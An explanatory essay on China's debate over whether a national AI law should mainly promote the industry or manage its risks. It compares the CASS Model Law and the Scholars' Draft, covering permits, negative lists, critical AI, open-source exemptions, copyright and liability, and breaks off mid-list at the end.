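# China's debate over an AI law for promoting industry or for managing risk

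## How China makes laws, and what "promotion" and "management" mean in them

Since 2023 Chinese legal scholars have argued over what a national law on artificial intelligence should mainly do. Some want a promotion law (促进法), a statute that helps the industry along with money, data and computing power. Others want a management law (管理法), which limits risks through permits, duties on firms and penalties. Many want some of each, and some would rather have no comprehensive law yet. The question became practical in June 2023, when the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature. Academics soon published full drafts of their own, which are not government bills. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the Model Law in August 2023. A group of law schools led by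 Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law followed with the Scholars' Draft in March 2024.

China already had AI rules at the time. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patchwork of separate laws, technical standards and rules for single sectors such as autonomous driving and finance. But the national rules that dealt with AI most directly came from ministries and agencies. A Chinese ministry can do far less by rule than the legislature can by statute, which is part of the case for an AI law.

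### What each rank of rule can do

Below the constitution, national rules in China have three main ranks: statutes, administrative regulations and departmental rules. The National People's Congress (NPC), which meets in full once a year, passes basic laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions. Its Standing Committee, the permanent body, passes most other statutes. The State Council makes administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies make departmental rules. Under Article 99 of the NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), statutes override regulations and regulations override rules.

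Article 91 requires ministries' departmental rules to implement a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, a ministry may not reduce the rights of citizens or firms, add to their duties, or expand its own powers. Where a subject falls to several ministries, they must ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a joint rule, which is why Chinese AI rules tend to carry several agencies' names.

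| Rule | Who makes it | New permits | New penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes | Any kind; only a statute may restrict personal freedom |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes, where no statute covers the matter | Any kind except restriction of personal freedom, within limits set by statute |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies | No | Warnings, notices of criticism and capped fines, where no statute or regulation covers the conduct |

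The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019) restricts who may create permits. Articles 14 and 15 give this power to the legislature, the State Council, local congresses and, within limits and at first for only one year, provincial governments. Ministries may fill in the details of a permit that a higher law has created, but may not create one themselves. A scheme that requires AI developers to get permission before they build or sell something therefore needs a statute, or at least an act of the State Council. Article 13 adds that a permit may be unnecessary where competition, self-regulation by a trade body or later inspection would be enough, so the choice between permits and lighter tools is an old one in Chinese law.

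Article 13 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) lets a ministry create fines where no statute or regulation exists, up to a ceiling set by the State Council. In a notice that November, the State Council (2021) set the ceiling at 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 US dollars), or 200,000 yuan for conduct that affects life, health or financial safety and has caused harm. A higher fine needs the State Council's approval, and no fine created this way may exceed what a statute or regulation already sets for similar conduct. The notice treats these fines as a stopgap. A ministry that wants to keep one, and thinks it belongs in a higher law, should ask for a statute or regulation.

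A fine of 100,000 yuan is very little for a large technology company. But a departmental rule can also spell out penalties that a statute already provides, within the statute's range, and those can be much heavier. Ministries lack these heavier penalties where AI raises a problem that no existing statute covers.

### From a ministry's draft to a vote

Most bills on economic or technical subjects begin in a ministry or agency. The 2019 revision of the drug law is typical. The State Administration for Market Regulation was the principal drafter and the State Council submitted the bill, according to *Drug Administration Law of the People’s Republic of China* on NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature. The State Council's legislative affairs department (since 2018 the Ministry of Justice) works between the drafting agency and the State Council, and organises the drafting of important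 laws on public administration.

When the State Council submits a bill to the Standing Committee, it must attach an explanation of why the law is necessary and feasible and how the drafters handled major disagreements. The Council of Chairpersons, the Standing Committee's leadership, then decides whether to put the bill on the agenda. It may first send the bill to a specialist committee, or advise the State Council to rework it.

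A bill normally gets three readings, at three separate meetings. At the first, the sponsor explains the bill and members discuss it in groups. At the second and third, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee reports on the changes it has made and the disputes that remain. After a meeting has considered the draft, it goes out for public comment for at least 30 days, unless the chairpersons decide otherwise. Broad agreement can shorten the process to two readings, and a narrow or urgent bill may need only one. A bill passes if a majority of all Standing Committee members vote for it. If disagreement over whether a law is needed stalls a bill for two years, the chairpersons may end its consideration. The drug law had its second reading in April 2019 and its third in August, when members passed it by 164 votes to none, with three abstentions.

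A bill usually appears in a plan long before any of this. The Standing Committee adopts a five-year plan and yearly ones, and the State Council has its own yearly legislative work plan, which it must coordinate with the legislature's plans. If a bill is in the State Council's plan, the government intends to work on it, and the legislative affairs department must track its progress. But the Legislation Law sets no penalty for missing a date, and the State Council's plan does not oblige the chairpersons to take up any bill.

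A bill's listing in a legislative plan is some sign that it will pass, but a poor guide to when. Three successive Standing Committees, the first of which took office in 2008, included the drug law's revision in their five-year plans before it passed in 2019. The revision of the penalty law was in the yearly plans for 2019, 2020 and 2021, as NPC Observer's *Administrative Punishments Law of the People’s Republic of China* shows, and it passed in January 2021.

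### Promotion laws and management laws

"Promotion law" and "management law" are working labels, not separate categories in the Legislation Law. Both types go through the same procedure and have the same rank. The clearest account of the contrast is Jiao (2018), *论“促进型”经济法的运行机制* ("On the operating mechanism of 'promotion-type' economic law"). Jiao calls the opposite of promotion-type law "restrict-and-prohibit" law, which is close to what people in the AI debate mean by management law.

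A promotion law encourages an activity, while a management law limits or forbids parts of it. Ordinary public law gives officials most of the powers and firms most of the duties. In Jiao's account, a promotion law reverses this by giving the government duties to fund, supply and encourage, and offering firms benefits they may decline. Sanctions are therefore weak. A firm that ignores an encouragement breaks no rule, and an agency that neglects its duty to encourage may face internal discipline or pressure on its head to resign, but seldom a lawsuit.

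The Small and Medium-sized Enterprises (SME) Promotion Law fits this description well. The NPC Standing Committee's *Law on Promotion of Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2002) opened with the aims of a better business environment, sound development and more jobs. Its chapters covered funding, start-up support, innovation, market development and public services, but none covered legal liability. Jiao notes that this version put no duties on firms. The 2017 revision made the support more specific. China Justice Observer's *Law on Promotion of Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* lists special funds in government budgets, optional development funds, and the deferral, reduction or exemption of taxes for qualifying small firms.

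The drug law is the opposite case. Its Chinese title, 药品管理法, contains 管理, the word scholars use for "management" when they speak of a management law, though English translators usually write "administration". Article 1, in the bilingual text from COVID Law Lab (2019), lists the law's aims as stronger control of medicines, their quality, the safety of those who take them, and public health. Under Article 51 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Drug Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), a drug wholesaler needs approval from the provincial regulator, a retailer needs it from the local one, and nobody may distribute drugs without the resulting certificate. The law penalizes others besides the seller. Under Article 120, anyone who stores or transports drugs that they know, or should know, to be counterfeit loses the income from it and pays a fine of one to five times that amount.

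Jiao's case for the weaker kind of law is partly that the stronger kind is hard to enforce. Regulators never have enough staff, so they punish selectively, and firms resent it. Regulators also need information from firms in order to punish them, and the harsher they are, the less firms tell them. Firms share more when they stand to gain something. Jiao acknowledges that a company can collect the benefit and then drop the conduct that earned it, and that officials who hand out favours attract lobbying. The "China Top Brand" scheme, for example, was meant to raise product quality, but many firms put their effort into winning over the officials who made the selections.

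A statute's title does not reliably show whether it is a promotion law or a management law. Jiao points out that the Clean Production Promotion Law, unlike the SME law, imposes a fair number of mandatory duties on firms and makes them liable for breaches. The Private Education Promotion Law (民办教育促进法) goes further by requiring anyone who wants to open a private school to first get official approval and a school-running permit. The authorities can close a school that opens without one. So a law with "promotion" in its name can require prior approval, the central tool of a management law, and a future AI law could do the same. To classify a law, one has to read each chapter to see what duties it imposes, who owes them to whom, and what happens if they breach them.

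The AI debate uses the labels in much this way. *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of short signed essays in a Beihang University journal. In it, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology classes incentives for research, talent, data and computing power as promotion, and state supervision and duties on firms as management. Cheng wants both in one statute.

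### The AI rules in force by August 2023

Three sets of departmental rules mattered most. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took the lead on each.

The rules on recommendation algorithms came first. The CAC issued them at the end of 2021 with the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator, and they took effect in March 2022. They cover the software that ranks news feeds, search results and offers. Firms must tell users about the algorithm and let them switch off personal targeting, and they may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithm with the CAC.

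In late 2022 the CAC and the same two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning images, sound, video and text that AI has made or altered. The rules took effect in January 2023. They require providers to verify users' identities, label synthetic content that might mislead the public, and remind users to get the consent of anyone whose face or voice they edit.

The CAC and six other bodies then issued interim measures on generative AI, after ChatGPT had set off a wave of Chinese chatbots. King & Wood Mallesons' *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), a law firm's survey of AI law, calls them China's first dedicated legislation on generative AI and says they took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China, but not research or in-house use. Providers must use lawful training data, respect intellectual property and keep forbidden content out of what their models produce.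 Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The measures also encourage innovation and the sharing of computing power, so they combine promotion with management.

None of the three creates anything called a permit. They rely on filings and assessments, as expected of rules of this rank. Their fines are limited in the same way. Where no higher law sets a penalty, the algorithm rules allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the upper figure is the State Council's ceiling. The generative AI measures set no fines of their own and refer to existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law.

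Zhou Hui, writing in the same Beihang collection, argues for a statute partly because the existing AI rules rank low and are limited in scope and tools. The argument is sound for permits and new penalties, but weaker for tasks that a ministry can already perform under older statutes. A State Council regulation would also remove part of the difficulty without a new law.

China also supported industry, though not through a national AI statute. Shenzhen had a local regulation to promote its AI industry. *论我国人工智能立法的定位* ("On the positioning of China's AI legislation"), a 2024 article, describes two separate lines of Chinese AI law, one for controlling online content and the other for developing technology and industry. The CAC's rules belong mostly to the first.

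### Why academics write draft statutes

Anyone in China may write a bill, but only the following may submit one to the Standing Committee: its own chairpersons, the State Council, the Central Military Commission, the National Commission of Supervision, the two highest judicial organs, the NPC's special committees, and any ten Standing Committee members acting together. Universities and research academies may not submit bills, so a professor's draft has no legal standing and no official body has to respond to it.

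Scholars still have good reasons to draft a law. Article 57 of the Legislation Law allows official drafters to invite experts to take part, or to hand the drafting of a technical law to a research institution. The legislature also has to collect opinions widely when it makes its plans, and it holds meetings with experts on technical bills. Scholars with a finished text can propose specific provisions in those discussions. Writing a full draft also tests an idea harder than writing an academic article does, because the writer has to decide which activities need a permit, which agency is in charge and how large the fine is.

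Both AI texts are labelled as proposals. The *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) came out of a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) research project that dealt with AI ethics review, and its subtitle presents it only as advice. DigiChina, the Stanford project that published the English translation, calls it an "unofficial scholars' draft", which makes it easy to confuse with Zhang Linghan's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists Zhang's draft as proposed and not enacted.

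The Beihang journal's editors wrote in May 2024 that the drafts had helped make support for AI legislation the mainstream view among scholars, though they still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules. The drafts' influence on the officials who write the actual bill is much harder to judge from outside, because the Legislation Law does not require anyone to publish a draft statute until the Standing Committee has taken it up.

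## The two academic drafts of 2023 and 2024

Both academic drafts combine support for industry with duties on firms, so neither is purely a promotion law or a management law. They differ most over permits. The Model Law would make some developers get a government permit before starting work, which no ministry can require by rule alone. The Scholars' Draft has no general AI permit and puts its heavier duties on systems that officials class as "critical".

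### The Model Law's permits and duties

Zhou Hui's team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published version 1.0 of the Model Law on 15 August 2023, the day the generative AI measures took effect. Its main tool is a "negative list" of AI products and services (Article 23). Anyone who wants to develop or offer something on the list must first get a permit from a new national regulator (Article 24). Providers of anything else only have to file details with the authorities.

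The permit covers research and development as well as sale, so a firm could need one before it has a product. An applicant must be a company or other legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge (Article 25). It also needs specialist safety staff, an ethics review system, an emergency plan and enough money. The regulator has 10 working days for an initial check of the documents and 45 days to decide, which it can extend by 10 (Article 27). A permit holder must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk (Article 29). Because AI firms update their models often, reapplying could trouble them more than the first application.

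The draft leaves the regulator to write the entire list, weighing how important a system is to the economy and society and how much harm an attack or misuse would cause. The regulator would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73).

The DigiChina forum *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (Webster and Zhou) collected five readings of version 1.0. Jason Zhou, whose employer Concordia AI led the English translation, and Mingli Shi both thought the balance between safety and innovation would depend on what went on the list. Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold the technology back. They are right, because a list confined to AI that runs power grids would free nearly the whole industry from needing permits, while one that included every large language model would let the regulator decide who may compete.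 The draft bans none of the listed items, so Johanna Costigan, another contributor, went too far in describing them as off-limits.

A product outside the list needs no permit, but its provider must file within 10 working days of launch and include a safety self-assessment (Article 44). The provider must also tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious (Article 35), manage risks throughout the product's life and keep the records for three years (Article 38), and carry out an audit at least every two years (Article 46). Listed systems also need technical documentation, a quality management system and a way for humans to take over at any time (Articles 42 and 50). Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who wrote for the Webster and Zhou forum, expected the new filings and assessments to overlap with those already required by China's data rules.

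Developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on, have specific duties under Article 43, whether or not their models are on the list. They must manage risks to national security and the public, set rules for the firms that use their models, and stop serving firms that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish an annual social responsibility report.

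A National AI Office would be in charge of both developing and managing AI (Article 12). The aim is to avoid what Chinese critics call "nine dragons governing water", where several agencies claim authority over the same subject. Shi noted that China's personal information law had given the CAC a coordinating role, but the market regulator, the industry ministry and the police still had responsibilities in the same field. Shi thought the new office would need powers of its own, and existing agencies would have to give some up. The draft meets only the first condition, because it lets the office investigate, summon and fine firms, but Article 12 leaves other departments with their present responsibilities.

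The support chapter (Articles 15 to 22) covers public computing power, data, university courses, investment funds and priority in state purchasing. Most of it takes the form "the State supports" or "the State encourages", with no sums or deadlines. The later chapters would give firms more definite relief. The regulator would list minor offences that it would not punish (Article 55) and run a "sandbox", a supervised trial with reduced liability (Article 56). A firm whose compliance programme passes an evaluation could escape administrative punishment (Article 69).

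A statute can add heavier penalties to the existing rules. Under the draft, a serious violation could bring a fine of 50 million yuan (about 7 million US dollars) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 61). The first figure is 500 times the ordinary ceiling for a fine that a ministry creates by itself. Working without a permit also carries a fine of up to 4% of revenue (Article 63), although that article cites Article 32, on public queries, presumably in error for Article 24. A developer or provider that neglects its duties and harms someone must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault (Article 66).

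### What the later versions changed

Version 2.0 came out on 16 April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

In the Beihang collection, Zhou Hui described a lighter system outside the negative list. Providers would file only after reaching a certain number of users. Firms that spend on AI safety would get tax credits, and cities in special AI zones would have more freedom to set their own rules. Zhou also proposed lighter personal-data duties for foundation model developers and special copyright rules for training data, which could include fair use and statutory licensing. Statutory licensing lets a developer use a work without the owner's permission, but the developer normally has to pay.

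Version 2.0 also dealt with a gap that Qiheng Chen had pointed out in the Webster and Zhou forum. Version 1.0 treated open-source models like any others, although their makers may be researchers who cannot afford ongoing compliance work. Version 2.0 could reduce or remove liability, on certain conditions, for those who provide free and open-source AI. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) quoted the economist Liu Gang, who thought the new text also made the legal limits on AI businesses clearer. Some additions increased regulation, such as an ethics committee and extra duties for state bodies and platform operators.

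The team launched version 3.0 on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025) ("A new approach to AI for good"). In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues summarise its contents, listing tax incentives and outside evaluation services for small firms, and a "safe harbour" that protects providers of generative AI from some liability. On the management side, the new version protects whistleblowers and adds rights for users.

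Together, the revisions moved the Model Law towards promoting industry. Wang and colleagues also see a turn towards incentives between versions 1.0 and 2.0. The team reduced the burden on firms outside the permit system, but kept that system and its negative list in both revisions.

### The Scholars' Draft, chapter by chapter

Zhang, Yang and colleagues published the Scholars' Draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, on 16 March 2024. The seven drafters came from six universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Their text has 96 articles, and the first opens with technological innovation and the healthy development of the industry, followed by regulation.

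The chapter on development and promotion (Articles 14 to 31) is more than twice as long as the Model Law's. It covers mostly the same topics, but some of its measures are more specific. Small and medium-sized firms should have access to public computing power (Article 16), and firms running key projects should get tax credits (Article 29). The state would also encourage insurance for AI products (Article 26).

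The draft's boldest provision in favor of developers, Article 24, would let them train models on other people's copyrighted material without permission or payment. The use must differ from the material's original purpose or function, and it must not interfere with normal use or unreasonably harm the owner. The developer must also mark the source conspicuously. That may be hard for a model trained on billions of web pages, and the draft does not explain what would count as adequate marking.

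Under Article 36, a text, image or invention made with AI can get copyright or patent protection if it meets the ordinary legal tests, depending on how much the user contributed. Only a person or a legal entity can own the rights, and they belong to the user unless the user and the AI provider have agreed otherwise. Users who seek protection must disclose whether AI produced most of the content.

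That article is in a chapter on users' rights (Articles 32 to 40). The Model Law has no such chapter. Under Article 35, people whose interests an AI decision may seriously affect can ask for an explanation. They can also reject a decision made by AI alone and have it made again with human involvement. Employers may not punish or dismiss workers on the basis of AI alone (Article 37).

The safety chapter begins with duties for all developers and providers. They must assess risks, themselves or through an outside body, before offering a product and again after a major change (Article 42). They must also report major incidents and label AI content. Article 49 requires a licence only where another law or an administrative regulation does.

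Heavier duties apply to "critical AI", which Article 50 defines by use, effect and size:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use
- other cases set by laws and administrative regulations

Officials identify these systems and announce the results (Article 62). A provider must then register within seven working days of receiving notice (Article 53). Developers and providers must have a dedicated safety unit, a named person in charge and an emergency plan, and must assess risks at least once a year (Articles 52 to 56).

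Existing departments, rather than a new AI ministry, would each supervise AI in their own field (Article 59), and a national mechanism would coordinate them (Article 58). The chapter on special uses sets short rules for nine areas, including courts, medicine, news and self-driving vehicles. Government bodies and courts, for example, may use AI decisions only as a reference. Developers of general-purpose AI must use "value alignment", training meant to keep a system's behaviour in line with human values, and report their safety assessments (Article 77).

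The international chapter supports global rules and help for developing countries, but it allows China to retaliate against countries that discriminate against its AI firms (Article 79). The liability chapter sets fines slightly above the Model Law's and varies the rules on compensation by risk. Ordinary providers pay for harm if they neglected their duties, while providers of critical AI must pay unless they prove they were not at fault (Article 85).

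| | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Regulate AI activity, protect national interests, promote safe development (Art. 1) | Promote innovation and industry, regulate AI activity, protect security and rights (Art. 1) |
| Prior permits | To develop or offer anything on the negative list (Art. 24) | No general AI permit; other laws may require licences (Art. 49) |
| Regulator | New National AI Office (Art. 12) | Existing departments, with a coordination mechanism (Arts 58–59) |
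| Heavier duties | Listed systems and foundation models (Arts 42–43, 50) | Critical AI (Arts 50–57) |
| Support for industry | Computing power, data, training, funds, state purchasing (Arts 15–22) | Similar, plus tax credits, insurance and help for small firms (Arts 14–31) |
| Training data | No copyright exception; version 2.0 proposed special rules | Copyright exception, with sources marked (Art. 24) |
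| Open source | Encouragement but no exemption (Art. 16); version 2.0 added conditional relief | Free and open-source AI excluded from the law (Art. 95) |
| Highest fines | 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue (Art. 61) | 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue (Art. 82) |

### One case under both drafts

Suppose a Chinese firm trains a large model and lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for free. A hospital uses the model to build a service that advises patients about their symptoms. One patient follows its bad advice and becomes seriously ill.

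Under the Model Law 1.0, a product needs a permit if it is on the list. If the list includes large models, the firm must get a permit before it starts development. If it includes medical advice services, the hospital needs a permit too, because Article 71 counts anyone who offers AI to the public, even without charge, as a provider. This definition also covers the firm. If neither product is on the list, both must file within 10 working days of launch.

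Both must also assess risk, the firm during design, training and testing, and the hospital before launch and while the service is running. Article 38 requires the firm to help by supplying its risk records, unless this would expose trade secrets. The firm must also cut off anyone who seriously breaks the law (Article 43). It could do that with a model on its own servers, but it cannot take back weights the hospital has already copied. The patient could seek compensation from the firm, the hospital or both if they had neglected their duties, and each would then have to prove it was not at fault. Giving the model away would not protect the firm, though it might under version 2.0.

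The Scholars' Draft, by contrast, does not itself require the firm to get a permit. The hospital needs the usual medical licences and may treat the AI's output only as a reference (Article 72). A service that advised patients with no doctor involved would be hard to reconcile with that rule. The hospital must assess the risks before launch, and again every year if officials class the service as critical because it affects patients' lives.

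The firm's model is so large that it might well count as critical AI, but Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the law. Read literally, the exclusion might even cover the hospital's service, which runs on an open-source model. In the Beihang collection, Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, gave a narrower version that would exclude only the act of providing open-source AI for free, because providers have little control over what others do with it. The law would then apply to the hospital but not to the firm. However, the draft does not define "open-source", and a firm that published its model's weights but kept its code secret or restricted how people used the model might not qualify.

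The hospital would therefore carry most of the liability. Article 90 places responsibility on those who build on a foundation model or use what is built. The model's original provider shares that responsibility if it knew, or should have known, about illegal use and did nothing, unless the model is open-source. If the service is critical AI, the hospital must prove that it was not at fault. The patient might still bring an ordinary product liability claim against the firm, but a court would have to accept that a free download is a product.

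The exemption would help open-source developers a great deal, but Article 50's duties could then fail to cover a very capable model because its developer gave it away. A hospital using such a model would have to assess it without having trained it, and would have no right under this law to see the developer's risk records.

### Is one draft centralised and the other flexible?

Wang and colleagues describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft as flexible and tiered. All five of their names also appear in Zhou and colleagues' record among the creators of version 3.0 of the Model Law, so they may not be outsiders.

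The Model Law is accurately described as "centralised" because it puts one office in charge of permits and the negative list, while the Scholars' Draft divides supervision among existing departments. "Precautionary" fits the Model Law's permits and its liability rules, which make every developer or provider that has neglected its duties prove that it was not at fault. The word fits less well outside the negative list, where a provider can launch before filing.

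Both drafts place heavier duties on a selected group of systems, but the Scholars' Draft also regulates AI outside that group. Its Article 42 requires every developer and provider within the law's scope to assess risks before offering a product, and its duties on data quality, harmful content and labelling are not limited to critical AI either. These articles do not support Wang and colleagues' claim that the draft requires compliance only after officials have designated a system as critical. Cheng Ying, one of its drafters, made a similar claim to Global Times, contrasting the EU's four levels of risk with a proposal that regulates only key AI. For a small firm with a low-risk product, the Scholars' Draft could mean more work before launch than the Model Law's filing, though the Model Law also requires testing and risk management.

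Each draft's flexibility would depend on decisions it leaves to officials. In the Model Law, the main decision is what goes on the negative list. The Scholars' Draft classifies a foundation model as critical when its computing power, parameters and use reach "a certain level", but gives no figure. A low threshold could bring most commercial models under the heavier rules.

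## The arguments for promotion, for management and for waiting

Zhang Linghan, who led the Scholars' Draft, set out the case for promotion in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) ("What kind of AI law does China need?"). Zhang argues that countries are competing over AI and its rules, and that nobody can be sure how the technology will develop. China should therefore make development the aim of its law, put people at the centre of the rules, and begin with regulation that suits its present stage and can be improved step by step. Zhang wants a statute of "general provisions", like the opening part of a civil code, that sets out shared principles and leaves much of the detail to other laws.

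In the Beihang collection, Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law defends this form by arguing that no code has ever held every rule its society needed, and that even China's Civil Code leaves gaps. Zheng says an AI law should set out what people already agree on and leave open questions, such as property rights in data, to later laws. Such a law might change very little. Zhi Zhenfeng of the CASS Institute of Law, interviewed in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) ("Give priority to encouraging innovation and supporting development"), warned that a law that tries to cover everything can end in empty principles. This objection applies only partly to the Scholars' Draft, because provisions such as its copyright exception would change what developers may do.

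Zhang also wants the law to draw on China's experience with earlier internet rules, which Zhang described more fully in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). Regulators stepped in when a particular use of technology began to cause public concern. They made the service provider responsible for its technology suppliers and its users, and they built on existing tools. For example, the labelling duty in the 2022 deep synthesis rules grew into separate labelling measures in 2025, backed by national standards. A statute could collect these tested tools in one place. But ministries and agencies created them without an AI law, so this history also supports the argument for waiting.

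### The premises behind promotion

In an essay in the Beihang collection, Zhang calls China a "leading chaser" and repeats Premier Li Qiang's line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Zhang concludes that the law should lighten providers' duties, leave room for mistakes, and relieve compliant firms of some administrative and even criminal liability. Cheng Ying adds that China lacks original theory, has weak supply chains and faces continuing pressure from the United States.

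Competition is a good reason to support the industry, but not necessarily to do so by statute. The State Council set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 in a 2017 plan, without an AI law. Lighter legal duties would also help only if existing or proposed duties were holding firms back. They would not help a firm that cannot buy enough advanced chips.

Promotion also looks safer if existing rules already control the main risks. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University came close to claiming this in May 2024, when they wrote that the risks had settled into familiar types, even after the release of stronger systems such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They argued that scholars had defaulted to risk prevention and neglected innovation, and that innovation should be the law's first aim.

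Two cases in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, a China Daily article (Cao, 2026), give this premise some support. Police in Jiangsu detained a man accused of using AI to invent a story about two officials, and a Shanghai court sentenced two developers to prison over an app that produced obscene content. The developers appealed, and the case was still open in January 2026. The authorities could act in both cases without an AI statute. But the claim that AI risks had become familiar is less convincing now. In 2026 China issued measures on AI companions and other human-like services because, as Zhang Linghan explains, users may become emotionally dependent on them and withdraw from other people.

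The remaining premise is that China's real gaps are in data, computing power and copyright. Cheng reports survey findings that Chinese developers mostly trained large models on foreign open-source datasets. Chinese datasets relied heavily on local government portals and major news sites, partly because copyright prevented the use of commercial data and academic databases. Cheng contrasts this with Japan, which had exempted training data from copyright limits, and with American court decisions that leaned towards treating training as fair use.

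Zhao and Zhou Ruijue justify state help by pointing to market failure. They argue that a firm with no serious rival has little reason to innovate, a firm with a huge user base can crowd out competitors, and early entrants may block others from shared resources. They still want the market to lead and the government to assist.

Of the three gaps, copyright is the strongest argument for legislation. The state can build computing centres and release its own data without an AI law, but it cannot let developers use other people's protected work just by announcing a policy, because the owners' rights come from a statute.

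### Management without the label

Hardly anyone in this debate campaigns for a "management law". Some scholars openly reject the promotion label. *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), by Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), opposes both a pure safety law and a pure promotion law. But those who stress risk also want AI to develop, and they defend binding duties within a law that supports the industry.

Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, who helped write the Scholars' Draft, gives the fullest list of such duties in the Beihang collection. They include the risk assessments and incident reports that the draft requires, and safety measures built alongside critical systems from the start. Yang would also prohibit some uses, including social scoring of individuals and software that reads people's emotions at work or in school.

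Zhou Hui's case for binding duties begins with the low rank of the existing rules. Ministries have limited power to create permits, but that doesn't explain why China should have them. Zhou argues that a negative list would help business. Because AI changes so fast, Zhou reasons, broad risk grades would leave firms guessing which duties applied to them, whereas they could look up a published list.

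This works only if the list stays short and stable, which the Model Law doesn't guarantee. Another worry is that China's lighter tools already work like permits. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rebuilding the purpose and rules of AI legislation around trust"), takes up Lin Huanmin's 2024 warning that filing before launch can become disguised approval. Lin proposes letting most firms file after launch, with continued monitoring, because a one-off filing gives regulators little information about how a model changes later. If Lin is right, a statute could reduce control before launch as well as add to it.

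Supporters of binding duties can also object that promotion clauses repeat industrial policy. Zhao and Zhou Ruijue concede that the Science and Technology Progress Law already covers cooperation between universities and firms and the commercial use of research, though they think AI needs rules of its own. Cheng's proposals for public money, tax relief and state purchasing read much like a policy plan. The objection is fair for clauses in which the state merely "encourages" something, but not for copyright exceptions and limits on liability, which change private parties' legal rights against one another. Those provisions help developers by limiting what authors or injured users can claim, so a legislature has to decide how much those groups should give up.

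The case for binding duties is most convincing on risks that existing rules miss:

- **Products.** Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law points out that the CAC's rules cover AI services because of the agency's remit. Self-driving cars and surgical robots are products.
- **Accidents.** Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, told Cao that the law on liability for accidents with self-driving vehicles had gaps. Shenzhen and Shanghai's Pudong district have local rules on these vehicles, but local rules don't settle the question for the whole country.
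- **Activity abroad.** Xu and Zhang Limei note that the three main sets of AI rules apply only within China, so a foreign firm may process Chinese users' data on servers elsewhere.
- **General-purpose models.** Zhang Linghan describes the generative AI measures as concerned mainly with content and services, with room left for development of the models themselves. That helps developers, but it leaves less control over risks that begin in a model before anyone offers it to the public.

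These problems show that ministries' rules are not enough, but a separate statute could deal with each one. The case for a comprehensive law needs a further argument, for example that separate laws would conflict. Wang Yi makes that argument, pointing to overlapping duties and different definitions of the same terms. Firms told Cheng's researchers that they already struggled to separate the assessment of large models from ethics review.

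### The case for separate rules first

Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University argues in *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024) ("The legal regulation of AI risk") that China should regulate AI by industry and by existing legal relationship, such as that between a doctor and a patient, because the same system can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Ding would apply the rules to those who use AI and to the finished products that contain it. Developers of the underlying systems would mostly regulate themselves, except where national security or major public safety is at stake. Ding would control companies mainly through tort law, under which victims sue after they are harmed, and would treat public authorities separately. According to Xu and Zhang Limei, a second article by Ding from the same year argues that China should meet practical needs field by field and consider a unified law afterwards.

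Tort law is a weak point in this plan. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system may be unable to show what went wrong inside it, a problem Wang Yi notes in AI cases generally. Ding's exception for public safety covers some of the largest dangers but not this ordinary problem of proof. Changes to tort law could ease the problem without a comprehensive AI law, for instance by making the company prove that it took care.

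Zhou Hanhua favours promotion but opposes a single AI statute. In *论我国人工智能立法的定位*, the 2024 article that separates content control from industrial development, Zhou argues that lawmakers should treat AI as a productive force and that regulating it as content produces rules that do not fit. Zhou proposes repealing or amending such rules across different branches of law in small, quick steps, because a one-size-fits-all statute could do damage that is hard to undo.

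Zhi Zhenfeng made the most developed case for waiting in July 2026, two months after the State Council had called for faster work on comprehensive legislation. Small, targeted rules have worked well, in Zhi's view, and they suit a technology whose uses differ so much. Court cases and local experiments will also give the drafters of a later national law more to go on. The time for that law depends on how well legislators understand three things:

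1. how AI develops
2. how industries use it, which determines what to regulate and how strictly
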